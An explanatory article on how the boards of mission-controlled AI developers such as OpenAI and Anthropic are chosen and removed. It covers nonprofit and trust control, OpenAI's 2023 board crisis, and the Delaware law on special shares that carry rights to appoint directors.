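# How directors of mission-controlled AI companies are chosen, renewed and removed

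## What are the ways of choosing the directors of a mission-controlled company?

A mission-controlled company is a business in which a mission body, and not just the investors, decides who sits on the board of directors. A mission body is a foundation or trust that has a public purpose and holds power over a company's board. For example, a trust company that manages the endowment of a school for low-income children controls Hershey, the American candymaker, which Hwang and Lund (2025) discuss alongside IKEA and other businesses under nonprofit control. Developers of artificial intelligence adopted the arrangement more recently. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the mission body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects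 a majority of the board.

How well a mission body guards its purpose depends a good deal on its appointment rules. If the company's managers, or a closed circle of friends, fill its seats, the body can keep all its formal powers and never use them against anyone. This is usually called capture, which means that a body comes to serve those it oversees, or one faction, instead of its stated purpose. Giving outsiders more say does not necessarily prevent capture, because outsiders include investors, who may be such a faction.

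### Boards, nonprofits, public benefit corporations and trusts

A corporation's board of directors has final authority over its affairs, and it picks and supervises the chief executive. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, and the state code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts every corporation's business and affairs under its board's direction unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders do not run the business, and a text on Open Casebook, a site for law-school teaching materials, describes their oversight rights as weak.

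Some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's. On other decisions, courts defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. A lawsuit that claims only that the board made a bad decision will therefore seldom succeed. The practical remedy is to replace directors, and only an elector, meaning whoever holds the legal right to elect a given director, can do that by voting.

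A nonprofit may earn money but may not pay out profits to the people who control it. It has no stockholders, so there is no obvious group to elect its board. Some nonprofits have members, who in law are people or bodies with a right to vote for the directors. Someone who pays a museum for a year's free entry may be called a member but usually has no such vote. Many nonprofits have no members in the legal sense. State attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf.

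A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock-market listing, gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity in the long term. PBC status changes what directors may and must consider, but not who elects them. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it wanted a trust on top of its PBC status because the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong to stockholders, and a duty to consider the public does not make directors answerable to the public.

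A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Usually the terms name beneficiaries, who can take a bad trustee to court. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no such beneficiaries because it is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim. Its core property is a special share that carries votes for directors but no claim on profits. Someone must still be able to enforce the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped draft the trust, reported that the trust agreement gave this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. It did not list the general public, although the trust's purpose is to benefit them.

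### Control without management

A body that can appoint and remove most of a board controls the company even if it never makes a business decision. If the LTBT's trustees wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to go, they could not dismiss him themselves because, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, their authority works through the make-up of the board. They would have to persuade the directors, or replace the directors they had elected with others, who would form a majority and could vote him out. Directors who know this have a reason to listen to the trustees well before the trustees try to replace them.

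Nasdaq's rules use a similar idea of control. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under those rules, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A controlled company need not follow some of the usual governance requirements.

This kind of control is limited because directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, and one who simply took orders from a trustee would risk breaching them. The electors also need to know what the board is doing. Under the 2023 agreement, the LTBT's trustees could request any information their task reasonably required, but the company could withhold some, including confidential customer information.

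The electors must also be willing to act against the people they elected, which is hard when they are the same people. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan to separate the company from the nonprofit, raised this problem about the OpenAI Foundation in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). All but one of the Foundation's directors then also sat on the company's board. The coalition argued that if they came to be loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire its directors would be "effectively meaningless". That seems right, though it shows only a weak incentive to use the power, and not yet a failure to use it.

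### Five ways to fill a seat

Election by stockholders is the default for business corporations. Each share normally carries one vote, and whoever has the most votes can fill every seat. Founders often hold shares with extra votes. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and a large AI developer, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes with a much smaller part of the equity. A charter can also reserve particular seats for particular classes of share. Anthropic's did so shortly before the company's listing, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three separate electors for its board. Stockholder election makes directors answerable to people with a strong financial interest in watching them.

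Nonprofits with members can instead let those members elect the board. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, does this. It gives the choice to a large group of people with no financial stake. But most members of a large organisation pay little attention to its board, so a well-organised minority can decide the election.

The members of a self-perpetuating board elect their own successors, with no outside electorate. Private universities, hospitals and grant-making foundations often work this way. Directors of ordinary companies also fill seats that become vacant mid-term, but stockholders vote on those seats when they next come up for election. Much of the appeal of a self-perpetuating board for a body with a mission is that investors and politicians cannot vote to take it over. However, the same rule also keeps out anyone who might correct the board.

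The OpenAI Foundation's existing directors elect new ones. In July 2026, OpenAI named David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to its boards, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

An outside body can also choose the directors. From the company's side, a mission body is one such body. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business, under special rights that no other stockholder has. Parent companies also appoint the directors of their subsidiaries. In principle, a government, a university or a learned society could hold the right. The method's strengths and weaknesses depend entirely on the outside body.

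Finally, a seat can come with another office, so whoever picks the office-holder also picks the director. The governor of California, for example, is a regent of the University of California while in office, with no separate vote for the seat. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a Foundation director, and Amodei is an Anthropic director, but chief executives like them may have been elected to their seats instead.

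### Hansmann's distinction

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the classic account of who controls nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that nonprofits exist in a market economy because of what he called contract failure. When people cannot judge what they are paying for, they have reason to prefer an organisation that cannot pocket the gains from cheating them. For example, a donor who pays for famine relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrives.

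Hansmann called the people who pay, as donors or customers, the patrons. He sorted nonprofits by who has the power to elect the board. In a mutual nonprofit the patrons have that power, as in a country club whose members elect its committee. An entrepreneurial nonprofit is largely free of formal control by its patrons and usually has a self-perpetuating board. The label "entrepreneurial" can mislead, since it may apply to a local hospital that rarely tries anything new.

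The OpenAI Foundation is entrepreneurial in Hansmann's sense. So, in effect, is the LTBT, although it is a trust and not a nonprofit corporation. Morley and colleagues compare the way its trustees choose their successors to the way the boards of hospitals and other commercial nonprofits choose theirs. But neither body fits Hansmann's account well. Hospital patrons who have no vote can still go elsewhere, and a charity's donors can stop giving. The Foundation hardly needs donors, because it held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group when the company reorganised in October 2025, a stake that OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. ChatGPT's subscribers pay the company, not the Foundation. The intended beneficiary of both missions is humanity at large, which is not a patron in any useful sense and could not practically vote. So there is no obvious group of patrons who could control either body in place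 of a self-perpetuating board.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann in the Michigan Law Review, argues that his theory of contract failure helps to explain only nonprofits that serve donors, and that those serving customers solve a different problem. It concludes that nonprofit law should be very different from what Hansmann urged. Hansmann had earlier asked, in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, whether charities, mutual clubs and commercial entrepreneurial nonprofits should be separate legal categories.

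*A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) argues that customers' difficulty in judging quality no longer explains which businesses are nonprofit. University rankings now give students a good deal of information about what they are buying, dental practices are mostly for-profit although patients can judge little, and the clothing company Patagonia took a nonprofit form in an industry where customers have no such difficulty. The paper instead explains the success of nonprofit businesses by their corporate purpose. On this view, a board that picks its own members keeps the purpose steady, and Hwang and Lund treat control by such a board as the common feature of nonprofit enterprises.

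The disagreement over why nonprofits exist bears on whether the lack of outside voters is a defect, but not on Hansmann's classification by control, which describes only who votes. If nonprofits exist to reassure people who cannot check the work, those people must place a great deal of trust in a board that no outsider can remove. If nonprofits exist to hold a purpose steady, the lack of outside voters looks more like an intended feature.

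### Nominating, electing, renewing, removing, rewriting

Election is only one of the decisions that settle who ends up on a board, and different people can hold each of them.

Whoever nominates the candidates matters, because voters have little to decide when there is only one. At most large companies a committee of the board chooses the nominees, and stock exchanges usually want independent directors on it. Anthropic's exemption as a controlled company allows it to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations, The Standard reported.

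The length of a term determines how often electors can replace a director without having to accuse them of anything. Major American companies have largely moved to electing every director each year, but Anthropic plans to split its board into three groups with three-year terms once most of its co-founders have left and their special voting share is gone. The LTBT's trustees served one-year terms under the 2023 rules. Morley and colleagues justified the short terms as a way for peers to reassess trustees often.

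The body that appoints directors is not always the only one that can remove them. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. But Not For Private Gain found that the company's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, although only the Foundation can name their successors.

The power to change the rules overrides all of these. An elector has less power than its listed rights suggest if other people can cancel them. The LTBT's 2023 design let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. After a close reading of the 2026 registration statement, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

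### Who chooses the choosers

If a mission body such as Anthropic's LTBT elects most of the company's board, someone must choose the members of that body. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees in office were to elect later ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the trust in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). This process is somewhat circular, because the people whom the trustees oversee helped select the trustees.

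Adding another body above the trust would only raise the question of who chooses that body. The chain of appointments has to end with owners, a wide electorate, a public official, or a small group that chooses its own members. The table traces this chain upwards at four AI developers. It includes Meta and Google DeepMind for contrast, because neither has a mission body that elects directors.

| Developer | Who chooses the company's directors or leaders | Who chooses the choosers |
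| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's sitting directors |
| Anthropic | The LTBT elects a majority; the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes for the other seats | Sitting trustees, under the rules of 2023, for the LTBT; the co-founders hold their company themselves |
| Meta | Stockholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Nobody; his votes come with his shares |
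| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's stockholders, among whom the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes |

At Meta and Alphabet, the ultimate power to choose directors rests mainly with the owners, and nobody has to judge whether they are fit to use it. At OpenAI, it rests with the Foundation's directors, a handful of people with no owners above them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware don't pick the directors, but they can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission when they appoint or fail to remove someone. At Anthropic, the power is divided between the trustees and the seven co-founders.

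## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board chose its own successors?

The nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation has chosen its own directors since its first year. Eighteen people sat on its board between December 2015 and March 2024. The public knows an unusual amount about their arrivals and departures because four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued. The trial of *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 put directors' testimony and executives' private messages on the record.

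### The directors as their own electorate

OpenAI adopted its bylaws, the internal rules of a corporation, in January 2016. They became public through its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities. Under the bylaws, OpenAI's only legal members were its directors, who became members when elected to the board and stopped being members when they left it. Only members could elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws, so the board chose its own successors and controlled the rules for choosing them.

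The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI had filed in Delaware a month earlier, rules out members. The two documents are hard to reconcile, but under either one, nobody outside the board had a vote.

Directors served one-year terms, and a majority of the members voting could re-elect or replace them. Nothing in the text stopped directors from voting for themselves. A director stayed in office until the members elected a successor, so the incumbent remained if they could not agree on one. The members could fill a vacancy for the rest of its term, but they had no duty or deadline to do so. The board could have from one to seven seats.

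The members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause, so they did not have to prove misconduct. If a majority of the whole membership signed a written consent, they did not need to hold a meeting or warn the director. On a board of six, that took four signatures. A meeting could require fewer votes, because a majority of the directors in office made a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) and a majority of those present could decide. If four of the six attended, three votes were enough.

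No seat belonged to a founder, a donor or the chief executive, and Altman had one vote like everyone else.

These rules may have changed before the board broke apart in 2023. By 2021 it had nine directors, two more than the 2016 bylaws allowed, so the directors had either amended the bylaws or ignored the limit. If they amended the bylaws, they may have changed other rules too.

### Who brought in whom

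Jonathan Levy, the incorporator who signed the founding certificate, had the right to appoint the first directors. After that, the sitting directors elected the rest. The day after Altman's dismissal, Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, pieced together who the directors had been from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. For the period up to the dismissal, the table uses his dates except where later testimony gives better ones.

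| Director | On the board | Arrival and departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 to February 2018 | Founding co-chair; left after a reported dispute over leadership |
| Sam Altman | December 2015 to November 2023, and again from March 2024 | Founding co-chair; four other directors removed him |
| Chris Clark | 2016 to about early 2018 | OpenAI's first chief operating officer |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 to autumn 2021 | Joined when Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he founded, gave $30 million |
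| Greg Brockman | 2017 to November 2023 | Co-founder; lost his seat on the same day as Altman |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2017 to November 2023 | Co-founder and chief scientist |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 to early 2023 | Co-founder of LinkedIn; Altman asked him to leave |
| Adam D'Angelo | From April 2018 | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 to November 2019 | Loeber found no official announcement of her arrival |
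| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 to November 2023 | Technology entrepreneur |
| Shivon Zilis | 2020 to March 2023 | A former adviser to OpenAI; Altman invited her |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 to July 2023 | Republican politician; left to run for president |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 to November 2023 | Researcher at Georgetown University, formerly of Open Philanthropy |
| Bret Taylor, Larry Summers | From November 2023 | Joined in the settlement that brought Altman back |
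| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | From March 2024 | The three directors then in office added them |

The tax filings list each year's directors but don't show whether the annual elections took place. Some of the names are also uncertain. A company blog post from March 2019 listed Zilis as a director while the home page still listed Yoon, and Loeber wondered whether the post was a mistake. It probably was, since Zilis testified at the trial that she joined the board in 2020.

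Formally, a majority of the board chose each new director, but often a single person seems to have made the decision. After Musk left the board, Zilis passed him information about OpenAI. She asked him whether she should stay close to the other founders to keep the information flowing, and he said yes. Altman then invited her to become a director, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

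Karnofsky's seat was part of a funding arrangement with Open Philanthropy. He resigned in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber took the seat to be permanent and inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner, his former colleague, to inherit it. A reader replied under Loeber's essay that the arrangement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have installed her. The bylaws support the reader's view, because members could not transfer their memberships and Toner needed the other directors' votes.

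PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reported that Musk testified he at first sought a majority stake in OpenAI and control of four of seven board seats, though he said growth would have diluted this. He did not get it. He left the board in February 2018, which OpenAI said was to avoid conflicts of interest, and D'Angelo joined two months later.

### Three empty seats in 2023

Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in the first seven months of 2023, and nobody replaced them. Hoffman had co-founded another AI company, Inflection, and announced that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* reported that Altman had insisted that he leave. The bylaws did not let Altman dismiss a fellow director by himself, but his request seems to have been enough in this case.

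Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times that the directors then failed for months to agree on who should fill the vacancies. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, thought this was how the board had shrunk to six members.

The directors may have been stuck over new appointments because any new director could have given one half of the board a majority. Three of the six, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, and the other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, did not. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and the two halves did not always vote as blocs. Sutskever soon joined the three outside directors in voting to remove Altman.

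Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, he agreed that he had been waiting for the right "board dynamics", which he said meant "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said a run of rapid departures brought this about, and that he had not been planning anything before then because a dismissal "was not feasible".

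According to Willison's account of the Times report, a group of researchers had earlier gone to the board to try to push Altman out, before leaving to form Anthropic. They failed, under the same rules but with different people on the board.

Altman tried in October 2023 to have Toner removed over a research paper she co-wrote that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that he told some directors that others already agreed she should go. OpenAI's spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Sutskever testified that he had supported her removal at one point. If Brockman had also agreed, Altman would have needed only one more vote.

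So both camps were counting votes on a board that had stopped growing. Loeber thought the dismissal of 17 November would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had enough stature to stop it. On the vote count alone, Loeber's claim is too strong, because the four directors who voted Altman out would still have been a majority on a board of seven. Two more opponents would have produced a tie, and three would have outvoted them. One more director could have made a difference only by persuading one of the four.

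### The settlement of November 2023

Altman and Brockman lost their votes when they lost their board seats. Only D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner could still vote, and under the rules filed in 2017 any three of them could elect or remove any director. If all four had resigned at once, no member would have remained to elect a successor. Anyone who wanted a new board therefore had to persuade at least some of the four to vote for it.

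By Sunday 19 November, Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors were trying to bring Altman back and replace the board, and were already reviewing candidates. One was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, according to Fortune's *OpenAI investors want Sam Altman back* (2023). On the same day, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that the talks had stalled over the board's make-up and role. The directors had agreed in principle to step down but had not formally done so, and they were vetting their own candidates to succeed them.

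Sutskever testified that the board and Anthropic's leaders also discussed a merger that weekend, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. He said Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the discussions ended very quickly.

Meanwhile, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. The senior managers unanimously asked for his return and for the board's resignation. Sutskever changed sides, and Fortune's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported on the Monday that he was threatening to quit unless the board, of which he was still a member, resigned. The other three directors still had a majority and could have outvoted him indefinitely, but the company might soon have had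 no staff.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that evening that OpenAI's governance would have to change. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but he left it unclear whether he would ask for board seats, Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*.

On 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court first released the thread with the names blacked out. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the version that came out at the trial, with the names restored.

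Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to one candidate, Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran games executive, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both candidates because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

Other names were well received. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Smith suggested two executives with Netflix connections, Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore. Scott called Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, "great", and went through a longer list that included Jeff Weiner, a former head of LinkedIn, and Amy Rao, a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He also offered himself, not very seriously, and Nadella disliked the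 idea.

By the evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Smith thought Summers was too risky because he was "so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept Summers given where things stood, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could phone Summers that night.

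GeekWire calls this Altman's proposal, but he used the word "accept", so he may have been passing on terms that the directors had offered or would at least tolerate. The outgoing directors certainly had some influence over D'Angelo's seat. He had voted to dismiss Altman, and Bloomberg reported that they pushed to keep him, partly because they wanted someone on the board who would remember what had happened.

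In the final compromise, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats and Altman got his job back. The directors kept one of their own on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and refused Altman's request for a statement absolving him of wrongdoing. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, was to review the affair.

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board on which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but the directors were negotiating with Altman, who was asking Microsoft what it would accept, so Microsoft could affect the outcome without speaking to them. Its executives did not get everything they wanted. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts, and of the thirteen candidates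 GeekWire names, leaving aside Scott and the three on Altman's list, only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined.

### Three directors choose four more

Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were meant to be a temporary board whose main task was to appoint a larger one. Fortune (2023), citing The Verge's sources, reported that Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the larger board. Word came a week later that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*). Microsoft ended up with a non-voting observer.

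Each of the three initial choices was very important because two votes are enough to elect a new director on a board of three. The people who settled those names on 21 November were in effect deciding who would choose all later directors, which may be why they argued about Summers at all.

Taylor and Summers also formed the committee that oversaw WilmerHale's review. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. After the review ended in March 2024, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and made him a director again (*OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). He had been off the board for less than four months.

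Three new directors joined at the same time: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former president and general counsel at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) describes the appointments as a possible response to criticism that the board had too few women. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in November, but that alone doesn't prove he got her the seat, because a former head of the Gates Foundation is an obvious candidate for a large nonprofit's board.

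The board now had seven directors, of whom only D'Angelo had served continuously since before the crisis. Neither the staff nor the investors had voted on any of them. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* observed that the old board had included academics and researchers, while the first new directors came from business and technology. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the newcomers lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

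### Influence without a vote

McCauley testified in a deposition, reported by Piedmont Exedra, that when she joined the board in 2018 she believed OpenAI's structure would let it "resist pressure from investors". She was right in the narrow sense that no investor could vote a director out in 2023, and none gained a vote afterwards. But staff and investors could still try to make directors resign, which was their only way to get a different board.

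OpenAI's employees had leverage because they were threatening to leave all at once. This put the directors in a difficult position even if they cared only about the mission. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that these were not among them. Nobody had the legal power to remove the board, so it could have held out if Toner was right, but a director loyal to the mission had a reason to resign if Sutskever was.

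The directors had all been elected by other directors, including Altman and Brockman, so they could not turn for support to an outside body that had chosen them and might choose them again. An outside elector could have heard both sides and then confirmed or replaced the directors. Instead, Altman and the directors who had dismissed him decided between them who would sit on the new board, with the company's largest investor advising him.

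It would have mattered a great deal who elected the directors. Investors with votes would probably have replaced them within days. A body devoted to the mission might have backed them, but it could not have stopped 770 people from resigning and would have faced the same choice as the board between the company and its principles.

Having no outside body to elect directors arguably did more harm earlier in the year, when the six directors disagreed about the board's vacancies and only they could fill them.

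Boards that choose their own successors need not fail to fill vacant seats. Sutskever blamed Altman's rushed dismissal on the board's inexperience, and more experienced directors might have filled the seats before they fell out. Hospitals and universities with such boards routinely replace departing members, and OpenAI had done so in 2018. By the summer of 2023, however, any appointment might have decided whether Altman kept his job.

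## How can a special share carry the right to appoint directors?

In 2023, no outside body elected OpenAI's directors. A company can give a foundation or trust the power to elect directors by issuing it a golden share, a share with special control rights and little or no economic value. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's LTBT both elect directors through special stock of this kind. How secure the arrangement is depends on its wording, because investors who lose the choice of directors may look for ways around it.

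### Building the right in Delaware

Suppose a company has a board of five and wants a foundation to choose three of the directors. The company has to put that right in its charter (formally the certificate of incorporation), which it files with the state and which overrides its bylaws.

The charter must first create a separate class of stock. Section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, allows a class to have full, limited or no voting powers, with whatever special rights and restrictions the charter states. So the company can create a class with a single share that pays no dividend, receives nothing if the company is sold, and carries a vote only on certain directors.

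Under section 141(d) of the Delaware Code, a charter may give the holders of a class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, for a term the charter sets. In this example, the foundation elects three directors on its own and the other stockholders elect the remaining two. Only the foundation can remove its three directors without cause.

The other stockholders might still try to delete the right. A charter amendment normally needs a board resolution and then the votes of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and the ordinary stockholders would easily outvote the foundation. But section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code, in *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, also requires a separate vote of any class whose powers, preferences or special rights the amendment would change for the worse. The class has this vote even if the charter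 gives it no vote on the amendment, so the holder of a single-share class can veto such a change. Delaware revised section 242 effective August 2026 but did not change this rule.

In the example, the foundation's three directors could also refuse to propose the amendment in the first place.

Delaware's courts read the class vote narrowly. Fox and Snap amended their charters in 2022 to shield their officers from some lawsuits, and holders of non-voting shares sued, arguing that they were entitled to a class vote. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in an opinion by Chief Justice Seitz (2024), because all stockholders had the right to sue officers and the class vote protects only rights that are specific to a class. The right to elect three particular directors clearly belongs only to the foundation's class, so the foundation could veto an amendment that abolished it. But an amendment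 elsewhere in the charter could make that right worth much less while leaving it intact, and the statute may not give the foundation a class vote on such an amendment.

### Ways to defeat the right, and the clauses that block them

The simplest way to weaken a foundation's right to appoint directors is to enlarge the board. If five seats become nine and the foundation still elects three, it loses its majority. Section 141(b) lets the bylaws set the number of directors unless the charter fixes it, and bylaws are easier to change than the charter. The charter can fix the number, but defining the right as a proportion, such as a majority of the directors, is safer because the foundation's seats then increase with the board.

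Section 141(d) also permits directors to have unequal votes. If each of the foundation's three directors had three votes on a board of nine, they could outvote the other six by nine to six. Directors appointed by others could have extra votes too, so the charter should rule that out.

A holder with only one or two seats can also lose influence through committees. Unless the charter guarantees its directors a place, a Delaware board can delegate most of its powers to a committee that excludes them.

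Issuing more voting stock mainly weakens a shareholder who elects directors with ordinary votes. An investor with 60 per cent of the votes drops to 40 per cent if the company issues half as many shares again to other people. New ordinary shares do not dilute a special share's right to fill particular board seats, because their owners cannot vote on those seats. New shares of the special class would dilute it, so the charter should authorise only one share of that class. Raising that limit normally requires a class vote, although section 242(b)(2) lets the charter waive this requirement.

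Many charters also let the board create new series of preferred stock by resolution, without a stockholder vote. The board could give such a series the right to appoint directors unless the charter forbids it.

Anthropic's co-founders guard against dilution with a single Class F share, which gives their company 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many shares the public owns, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

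A merger is a less obvious threat to the special share. The company can merge with another, which may be an empty shell set up by its own managers for the purpose, and the merger agreement can replace the charter and turn the special share into cash or ordinary stock. Delaware courts treat a merger as separate from a charter amendment, so the class vote in section 242(b)(2) does not apply. The charter can guard against this by requiring the holder's consent to any change in its rights, including a change by merger. U.S. Steel's charter, quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, forbids certain acts without consent whether they happen "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise".

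A merger also needs the board's approval, so a foundation that elects most of the directors has some protection without such a clause. It shouldn't rely on this, because directors have duties to the stockholders and might feel obliged to accept a very high offer.

Under Section 151, stock can convert into another class, or the company can buy it back, at the option of the holder or the company or when a specified event occurs. If the charter let the company force either one, its board could end the holder's power to appoint directors whenever it liked, so the charter should leave any such choice to the holder. Conversion can also be harmless or useful. For example, Anthropic's Class N stock, which belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, has almost no votes but becomes ordinary voting stock when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

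If a share passes to a new holder, the right to appoint directors would normally go with it. The charter can ban transfers, end the special rights on a transfer, or make votes depend on who owns the share. At the dating company Bumble, a share carries ten votes if it belongs to the founder or the investment firm Blackstone, and one vote if it belongs to anyone else. A stockholder argued that this "identity-based voting" was illegal, but Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld it in 2023. These clauses don't protect against someone taking over the foundation itself, because the foundation would still own the share.

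Finally, the right can expire. Section 151 lets a charter tie a share's rights to events outside the charter, including a decision by any person or body, even the company itself. A foundation's right would be nearly worthless if it ended when the company's board judged it unnecessary, so an expiry clause should depend on an event that the other side cannot easily bring about. Anthropic's Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained at the company for 90 days, whereas the LTBT's Class T share has no expiry date.

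### Why the charter beats a contract

A company could instead promise by contract to put the foundation's candidates on its board. The case of Moelis & Company, an investment bank, showed the risk of this.

Ken Moelis took Moelis & Company public in 2014 and kept 96.8 per cent of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). An agreement with the company required his approval for most important decisions and let him name candidates for a majority of the board. The company promised that the board would recommend his candidates to stockholders, fill vacancies with them and have no more than 11 seats.

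A pension fund that held shares in the bank sued in 2023, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down much of the agreement. Under section 141(a), only the statute or the charter can take decisions away from the board, and this agreement was a contract. Laster, who also decided this case, let Moelis keep naming candidates but rejected the promises about recommendations, vacancies and board size. He said Moelis could have got most of what he wanted through the charter or a special class of stock.

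The decision alarmed companies with similar agreements, and the legislature acted quickly (DLA Piper, *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions*, 2026). Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions, or will first get their approval, despite the general rule that the board runs the company. The section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis appeal continued.

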